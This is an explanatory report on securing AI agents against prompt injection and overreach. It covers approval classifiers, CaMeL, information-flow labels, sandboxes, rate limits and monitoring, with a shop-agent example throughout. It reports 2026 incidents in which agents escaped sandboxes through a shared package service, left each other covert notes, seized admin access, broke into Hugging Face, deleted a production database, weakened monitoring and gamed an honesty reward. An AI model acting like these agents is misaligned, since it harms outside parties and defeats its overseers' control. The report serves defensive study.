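Zhu and Wang's system did poorly on legitimate tasks partly because of the models they used. In 67 of the 108 trials, the model produced a malformed request. When they tested the system without a language model and supplied correct certificates themselves, it finished 43% of legitimate tasks outright, the same share as without certificates.

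### Which actions should a person approve?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a more detailed list for its coding agent, with over twenty default rules in four groups. In the shop's terms, they would cover:

- deleting order records or sending customer data to outsiders
- switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
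- using credentials the agent came across, or running code from an unknown source
- skipping a required review, or changing something that other staff depend on

Reading an order or drafting a reply needs no approval under such a list. A refund is irreversible in practice, so the manager should probably review it first.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions is a weak safeguard if they approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

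More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the drop in refusals over a session suggests that the number of prompts is a large part of the problem.

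The Frontier Model Forum worries that permission prompts create an "illusion of oversight" when people click through them. Asking for fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may find more to dislike in a plan, but they evidently read some of it. Progent also asks for approval rarely, on only 6% of its policy updates in testing. With this approach, the shop's manager would see one list of 14 names and amounts instead of 14 dialog boxes.

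### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides on the user's behalf whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic made this the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026.

Actions that only read files, or that edit files inside the current project, skip the classifier. For everything else, a quick first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the classifier's model rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

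The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

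Published error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a safety testing company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in running software systems | 81% |

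The first two rows come from Anthropic's original tests, in which the classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. The next two come from Anthropic's August report. The last comes from an outside stress test earlier in the year, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which don't go through the classifier.

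The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overreach, although it represents only about nine cases. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Ambiguous requests make this mistake more likely, which may also help explain the 81%.

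On the testers' commands, the classifier did far better than the testers themselves. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, while they blocked only six that it let through. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its product is more useful when it can work longer without interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

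### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Rules written in advance also block legitimate work. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a certain file. The agent may have to search a cloud drive and open several files to find the right one, but a policy drafted from the request could easily leave out permission to search. When they removed ToolFence's ability to add permissions during a task, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 35.8% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 44.3% with that ability and 40.1% with no protection.

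Better drafting would help, but models often get the details wrong. Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models, which identified the general kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Stricter checks on the certificates would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have cut the share of legitimate requests that produced any draft from 33% to 14%. Booth and colleagues raise the underlying problem of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but leave it open.

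The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining fixed limits with classifiers, because an agent with only fixed limits may not be useful enough. Progent can similarly combine two layers of rules. People write a few permanent rules, which the rules drafted for each task can't override. The shop could permanently forbid refunds to any account other than the one that paid, and let the $100 limit vary with the task. A customer with a broken $140 teapot would then have to wait for the manager to approve an exception.

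That works if exceptions are rare. If every third complaint needs one, the manager will probably raise the limit to $1,000 and leave it there. Programmers already loosen limits in a similar way. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written their own rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

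## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted data cannot direct its actions?

A policy on tool calls can stop a $900 refund, but by then planted text may already have led the model to propose it. A stricter design keeps such text from influencing the choice of action. The agent makes its plan from the user's request before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Emails, web pages and tool results can then supply values for the plan, such as an order number, but they can't add a step to it.

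The manager's refund request is detailed enough for such a plan: fetch this week's emails, pick out the complaints, look up each order, refund it and send an apology. If one complaint contains an instruction to forward the customer list, the agent doesn't forward it, because the plan has no step for forwarding anything.

Models can't reliably keep instructions and data apart, so the software around them has to enforce the separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that no widely adopted solution exists inside the model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open research problem.

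### Two models and an interpreter

Simon Willison proposed the basic design, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables, which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this pattern. Suppose the manager asks the shop's agent to send a new cup to the customer who reported a broken one, at the new address in the customer's email. The planning model might write this program:

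```
email   = find_email(topic="broken cup")
address = ask_reader("What is the new address?", email)
ship(item="cup", to=address)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. In the shop, it would go like this:

1. The planning model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It never receives the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the text in the variable "email".
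3. The line with "ask_reader" sends that text to the quarantined model, which returns an address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The word "cup" comes from the manager, while the address comes from an outside email.
5. Before the shipping tool runs, a policy written in Python receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

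If the email also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, that instruction may well mislead the quarantined model. But the model can only return an address, and the program has no line that sends the list.

The sender can still choose the address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and policies. Separating the two models protects the control flow, meaning which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The tags and policies protect the data flow, meaning the values passed to those calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as execution that stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch.

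CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before anything runs. For example, if a rule requires approval before the agent isolates a computer and the program has no approval step, CaMeLoT rejects the program and returns the path that breaks the rule to the planning model to fix. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

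### Labels for trust and secrecy

Tagging values in this way is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adapts the technique to agents. FIDES gives every piece of data a label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

When the agent derives a value z from x and y, the new label follows from the old ones:

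- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who could read both sources may read the result.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the context.

Before each call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call, and any argument that has to be trustworthy, came from a trusted context. A tool may send data out only if the call meets that same condition or everyone who would receive the data is permitted to read it.

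Either condition is enough to allow a message to be sent, because each limits the damage. In a trusted context, no outsider's text can have triggered the message, so the software allows it on the assumption that the user meant to share the data. In an untrusted context, an injection may have triggered the message, but it can only reach people who already had access to the information.

In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to know them yet, has also emailed. If emails count as untrusted, the labels are as follows.

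| Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Priya's email | Untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | Untrusted | Alex, Marco |
| Draft reply to Marco | Untrusted | Alex |

The agent had read both emails when it wrote the draft, so the draft's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Sending the draft to Marco fails both conditions, so the agent has to ask Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the sales figures, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the agent could send the reply without asking.

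This example involves no attack, so the labels can also prevent honest mistakes. But the draft would have the same label even if it contained only something harmless, such as a suggestion for lunch.

### How labels spread

An ordinary agent puts all tool results into one context, so once it reads an outside email, everything the model produces afterward must be treated as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such agents, points out that they can't usefully be given an email tool that checks whether its inputs are labelled as trusted, because the check would always fail.

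FIDES slows this down by storing untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. To summarise three emails for a colleague, the agent fetches them into one variable, has a quarantined model write the summary into a second, and passes the second variable to the messaging tool. The summary is untrusted, but the user's request still determines whether to send it and to whom.

Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether anyone did. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the planner open a variable and read the full text, but this makes the planner's context untrusted from then on.

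Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid needless violations. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduced the number of approvals on the AgentDojo test by a factor of up to 1.9. It also makes each approval riskier, because a user who vouches for an email containing a planted instruction removes the protection for everything that follows.

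### Security and lost tasks

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without label checks. FIDES without these checks allowed 21, because the planner could open variables and read the planted text. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent.

That zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but the researchers reclassified them by hand. Across the agents they tested, the reclassified cases included calls that the policy had blocked, messages that it permitted, and attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. A user who receives a falsified summary might count an altered text as a success.

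The checks are expensive in completed tasks. These are the completion rates with no attack under way:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the design rules out. More than 40% of the banking and messaging tasks need the planner to react to what it finds, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables, and a stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

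Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original FIDES and CaMeL papers, say these protections reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They object that the comparison requires the protected agent to finish without human help but runs the unprotected one as if a person had approved every step. A company that would otherwise ask an employee to approve each payment should also count the approvals it saves.

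The loss of performance is larger when an agent works a computer through its screen, since it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL's planner write programs in advance that covered every likely situation, such as a login page or a cookie banner. These programs averaged 213 lines, about four times as long as those for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, this approach kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

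### When agents and tools work in chains

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another, an arrangement companies increasingly use. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent kept the summary from its own planner but included the text in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

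When each agent has its own CaMeL, data sent by one agent can still reach another agent's planner. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the test's attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap would presumably succeed more often. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

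A chain of tools can cause a similar problem within a single agent. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures, summarises both and sends an email. Each call is permitted, but together they put salaries into an outgoing message.

ChainCaps gives every value a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the new budget B(y) is

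B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever do. If salaries may only appear on screen and the industry figures may go anywhere, a summary of both may only appear on screen. A value can lose permissions along the way but never gain any. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a call goes through without a special release, every source that contributed to it had permission to reach that destination from the start.

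ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changes. In 82 test tasks with five models, it reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to under 5%, while the agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. Most of the remaining attacks moved data where the proxy couldn't track it, for example by writing a script to be run later.

The budgets work well only if the tools are described well. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and let only half of the legitimate tasks finish. Its budgets also spread as labels do. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks, or 20% when it reset the budget between tasks. Liu tested its core engine separately and found that a budget for the whole session stopped leaks only by also refusing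 unrelated work.

### Use in products

Microsoft has begun to build labels into its developer tools. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. An experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, adds similar support, but it doesn't yet cover all tools or other companies' MCP servers.

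GitHub's MCP server can now label the content it returns as public and untrusted if it comes from a public project, or private and trusted if it comes from a private one. An agent that has read both kinds can't post to a public project on its own, which addresses the kind of leak that the NSA described. The labels are only approximate, because a stranger's bug report is labeled trusted if an employee pastes it into a private project.

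In Agent Framework, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the shop's mailbox tool, every complaint is therefore treated as trusted, just like the manager's request. Microsoft is considering a stricter default and has asked developers whether they would accept it.

### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, and the agent takes the same series of actions in both, then everything an outsider can observe in the data afterwards must be the same. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider learns from the choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when the shop's bank balance is low, the supplier can infer from the email that the balance is low, even though the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee,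 but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) takes a different approach, with computer-checked proofs. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection never lets an attacker tell apart secrets that the imaginary agent would have kept indistinguishable.

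For example, suppose Alice lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes the agent send the calendar reveals only what a meeting request would, so the agent passes. It fails if the injection also gets it to include a password reset code.

The main theorem is that every plan is secure in this sense if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has read the email but before it looks up a secret is too late, because the agent may still hold private data from an earlier session. The drawback is that an assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to it.

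The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of the agent's steps. It also requires the surrounding software to meet seven conditions. For instance, all tool calls and all reading of untrusted content must go through the control, and outsiders must not be able to write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers breaks the condition on trusted sources, and an agent that carries memories between sessions can break another of the seven.

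Even where the theorem applies, an agent that counts as secure can still leak a secret. If the plan lets an outsider guess a secret code and learn whether the guess is right, the definition of security also permits an injection that reveals the whole code, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter property to address this, but leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, which would include a refund to the wrong person.

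### False values in permitted places

In the example with the cup, someone other than the customer could write in and give their own address. The program would run as planned and send the cup to the wrong house. A policy could block any address taken from an email, but then the agent couldn't do what the manager asked. The shop would do better to check the sender against the name on the order, but someone would have to anticipate this case.

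Free text is harder to check than an address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a quarantined model drafting a reply can write whatever the attacker wants, including planted instructions for the user's colleagues. Even if the draft goes to the right people through the right tool, the next agent to read those instructions may have no protection against them.

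A false value can also make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner included a routine step for closing cookie banners, and a fake banner inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to a malicious site. Policies on values help little because the effect of a click at a given point depends on what the screen shows there. The researchers tried having a second model check each click, but attackers could fool that model too.

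### Why overreach remains

Labels record where information came from, not whether the user wanted a particular action, so they can't stop an agent that goes too far on its own. When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, no outsider had planted anything. If the file with the access token had counted as one of the company's trusted files, the deletion would have met the condition for a trusted action.

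Costa and colleagues found a mild case in their tests. A user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that one looked suspicious from its large amount alone, without opening the untrusted transaction descriptions, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the context was still trusted.

A plan fixed in advance leaves an agent less room to improvise when a call fails, and the manager can read it before it runs. But the planning model can also misjudge its authority when it writes the plan. If it decides to issue the refunds from an account with no limit, every value in the call is trusted, so only a separate rule on accounts or amounts will stop the payment.

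## How can isolation, rate limits and reversibility contain the damage?

If the payment service caps refunds at $1,500 a day, the shop can't lose more than that in a day through refunds, whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction, misjudged its authority or had the wrong settings. Other controls restrict what the agent can reach or make its actions easier to reverse.

### Sandboxes and network limits

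Sandboxes differ in strength. A container gives an agent its own files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that core can let the agent out. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, is usually harder to escape but needs more memory and starts more slowly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI required every run in the affected research environment to use a small virtual machine.

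A sandbox with an open internet connection does little to protect anyone else's machines. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of permitted destinations. The shop's agent needs the mail service, the order database and the payment service, so its list has those three entries, and connections to any other server fail. But the list doesn't restrict what the agent sends through a permitted service, so the agent can still email the customer file to a stranger. To prevent that, the shop would also have to limit the agent's recipients, for example to addresses that appear in an order.

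Credentials are safer outside the sandbox. A small program called a proxy can add the payment key to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use the payment service without holding the key. Anthropic now asks outside testers who run hacking tests on its unreleased models to use a strict version of this arrangement. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the interface that serves the model, the keys for that interface stay outside, and the testers check the configuration before every evaluation.

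Each run should also have its own credentials. If the refund run goes wrong, the shop can cancel that run's key without stopping its other agents.

### How isolation failed in 2026

In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave each agent a separate sandbox with no direct internet connection. But all the sandboxes could reach the service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Sandboxed agents can therefore get out through a shared service that has internet access.

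The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. It tried to get online by attacking the package service but failed, leaving a file behind. Within a week other agents were using the service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. After the service crashed in early July, OpenAI blocked the parts it knew to be vulnerable and limited the requests that agents could make. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began to get out through a different flaw in the same service.

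On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through the package service instead.

Shared credentials made the failure spread. OpenAI had given many runs the same login for the package service, which let agents leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. In June some agents used that login to gain administrator access. One agent later found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them where agents in other runs could use them. Separate logins that could only download packages would have made all of this harder, though perhaps not impossible. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July, and within days agents found another way to leave messages in the same service.

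Anthropic's tests showed that telling an agent it has no internet access doesn't close the network connection. It may also falsely reassure people who read the prompt, making them less likely to check the connection. The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so the isolation protected Anthropic but not the outside companies that Claude attacked.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar failures at other developers. During a security test, a Meta model got online and broke into another company. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

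Anthropic admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if both depend on the same package service, one flaw in that service can defeat both. Even a rate of one in 10,000 is not very reassuring for a laboratory that runs a test thousands of times with agents that search for weak points and share what they find.

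### Rate limits and spending limits

Suppose the shop asks its agent to remove duplicate entries from a table of 10,000 customer records. The agent mistakes every record for a duplicate and deletes 50 a second. The manager notices after five minutes.

In general, if a table has N records, the agent deletes r of them per minute and someone stops it after t minutes, then

records lost = min(N, r × t)

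At 3,000 deletions a minute, the agent could delete 15,000 records in five minutes, which is more than the table holds. It empties the table in 200 seconds, 100 seconds before the manager arrives. If the database accepts at most ten deletions a minute, the agent deletes only 50 records in those five minutes.

The result depends on how soon someone notices. If the agent starts in the evening and nobody looks for eight hours, ten deletions a minute add up to almost half the table. A second limit of 100 deletions a day takes care of that:

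| Limit | Lost after 5 minutes | Lost after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 a minute | 50 | 4,800 |
| 10 a minute and 100 a day | 50 | 100 |

A database's rate limit has to count records rather than requests, because a single command can delete a whole table. A limit of ten requests a minute would probably not have saved PocketOS's database. The limit should also cover all of the shop's agents together, because twenty agents that can each delete ten records a minute can together delete 200.

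A person has to set the limit somewhere the agent can't change or bypass it, preferably in the database or the payment service itself.

The same logic applies to spending limits. The shop could back up its daily cap by paying refunds from a separate account that holds only $1,500, which would limit the loss even if the payment service's own limit had a bug.

Limits also interrupt chains of mistakes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it with actions based on it. The shop could have the database suspend the agent's access after 50 deletions until the manager reviews them. The agent would then have to stop before, say, cancelling the orders of customers no longer in the table.

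These limits also slow legitimate work. If 3,000 of the records really are duplicates, removing them at ten a minute takes five hours, and with a limit of 100 a day, it takes a month. The manager would need to raise the limit for that one task, ideally after checking what the agent will delete.

### Staging copies and dry runs

One way to check is to let the agent work first on a staging copy, a replica of the live system that customers don't use. The agent removes the duplicates there, the manager compares the result with the original, and the shop applies the change to the live table only if the result looks right. Payment companies commonly offer something similar, a test mode that accepts made-up card numbers and moves no money.

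A staging copy protects the live system only if the agent can't reach the live system from the copy. The agent at PocketOS could reach it. According to The Hacker News, models in some of Anthropic's October cases were supposed to fill in dummy forms, but a faulty set-up prevented this, and they submitted sensitive forms on real websites. A staging copy that contains real customers' addresses also needs its own protection.

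A dry run, in which the tool reports what an action would do without doing it, is quicker. For the duplicates, the database might report that the command would delete 10,000 records, and a manager who expected 300 would cancel it. The report has to come from the database rather than the agent, because a model that has misunderstood the task will probably misdescribe the result as well.

Data can change between the dry run and the real one. New customers may sign up, so the approval should cover only the exact records listed in the dry run, even if the same command matches others an hour later.

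Neither method helps much in predicting how people outside the shop will react. A staging copy can confirm that 14 apologies would go to the right addresses, but the customers might still find them insulting.

### Backups and undo

The simplest way to make an action reversible is to delay its permanent step. When the agent deletes a record, the database can hide it and erase it only after 30 days. If the agent's login can hide records but not erase them, the worst it can do to the table is easy to reverse. The shop could also hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes and send refunds in one batch at the end of the day, so the manager has time to cancel them.

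Backups cover cases where the data really is gone. If the shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. and the agent empties the table at 5 p.m., restoring the backup loses 15 hours of changes. Many databases can also keep a log of every change, which the shop can then replay up to the moment before the deletion. Both the backup and the log must be out of the agent's reach, which the backups at PocketOS were not. Practising a restore also helps, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

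Undoing one change is much easier than recovering from an agent that has had control of the whole system. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by its models and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, because an agent with administrator access could have left changes that nobody had found.

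Copied data can't be recalled. Hugging Face could make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it had no equivalent fix for stolen private code and datasets. It had already replaced two credentials before OpenAI got in touch.

Developers can sometimes undo training as well. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before this behaviour appeared, losing three days of training.

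### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and at first cut off all outgoing connections from the affected environment. It later removed the package service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that agents will take over some part of the system. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web pages that some tasks need. Each of these runs has separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster, and a compromised run should not be able to change either. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and it plans to have its own models attack the defences regularly. When it published the plan in August, it was still building parts of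 this, including a tool to halt particular kinds of test across the company.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude might have been online. It brought them back in stages with stronger isolation. Anthropic now wants outside testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before a series of runs. This test should be done without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

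In April, before any of these events, Anthropic began its largest commitment of staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Axios reported the move together with the pauses, which makes it look like a response to the incidents. Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

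On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice, The Hacker News reported. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the halt will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic considers the cases behind this decision much less severe than the summer's break-ins, yet the halt is broader than the summer's pause in hacking tests. The broader scope makes sense because the false police tip came from an exercise that had nothing to do with hacking.

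### What isolation costs

A shop's agent can't issue refunds from inside a sealed sandbox. It could draft refunds for the manager to send, but then the manager would do part of the work the agent was meant to take over. In practice, most companies therefore have to choose how narrow to make the agent's connections.

Laboratories can isolate their agents from live networks more easily, but isolation makes their tests less realistic. An agent that browses the web for customers will encounter pages that change, forms that fail and sites that block it, and saved copies of websites reproduce only some of these problems. An artificial environment can also distort the results if the model recognises that it is artificial.

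Isolation can add to the pressure to escape, as it did for the agent that couldn't open its files on Google Drive. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. OpenAI says that at the scale of a training run, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

Some tests need the live internet. When these tests involve unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope.

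## How are agents monitored, and how fast is trouble noticed?

A monitor is software, often another language model, that reviews what an agent does or writes and can raise an alarm or block a step. Companies need monitors because permissions and sandboxes can fail without anyone noticing. In 2026, developers took from about a day to seven months to discover what their agents had done. Anthropic had records of its own cases all along, but nobody had read the relevant ones.

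### What a monitor can watch

| Source | A warning sign in the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A $900 refund | Actions inside a program that the agent runs |
| Network traffic | A connection to an unfamiliar server | Misuse of a permitted service, such as email |
| Effects on systems | Twice the usual number of refunds by noon | Harm that looks like normal business |
| Written reasoning | A plan to use an account with no refund limit | Anything the model doesn't write down |

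Tool calls are the easiest actions to record because the harness handles every one. But if the agent writes a program and runs it, the harness may record only that a program ran. Network equipment and the affected systems keep their own records, which also cover what the program did. For example, a shop's database can log a deletion whether it came from a tool call or a program.

OpenAI's alarms in the Hugging Face case came from network and system records. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks a network's machines for services it could connect to. The alarm on 5 July followed a crash of the service that supplied software packages, and the one on 19 July followed unusual requests involving identities and permissions. Such alarms work even if nobody knows what the agent is trying to do, but they come only after it has started acting.

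Monitoring a model's written reasoning can give an earlier warning, because a model often describes a plan before acting on it. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, but had focused less on research tests. It believes its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic expects monitoring to get harder as models advance, and OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

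### Before, during or after the action

A check before each action, such as the approval classifier in Claude Code, can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly, often based on a single step. A live monitor follows the whole run and can end it when several steps together look wrong. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards. It can't prevent harm in that run, but it has time to reread long transcripts and compare thousands of them.

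Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live. For most tests, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a developer reviews a random 5% of its transcripts, it has about an 81% chance of completely missing an incident spread over four runs, like the one with Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has since built a live classifier that watches for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get online. When it detects any of this behavior, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to most other work that agents do inside the company.

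Anthropic now requires outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. It also asks them to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, because an attack that is the assigned task on one server may be a crime on another. The shop's monitor likewise needs the manager's $100 limit, because without it a $900 refund for an expensive tea set could look reasonable.

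### What a log has to record

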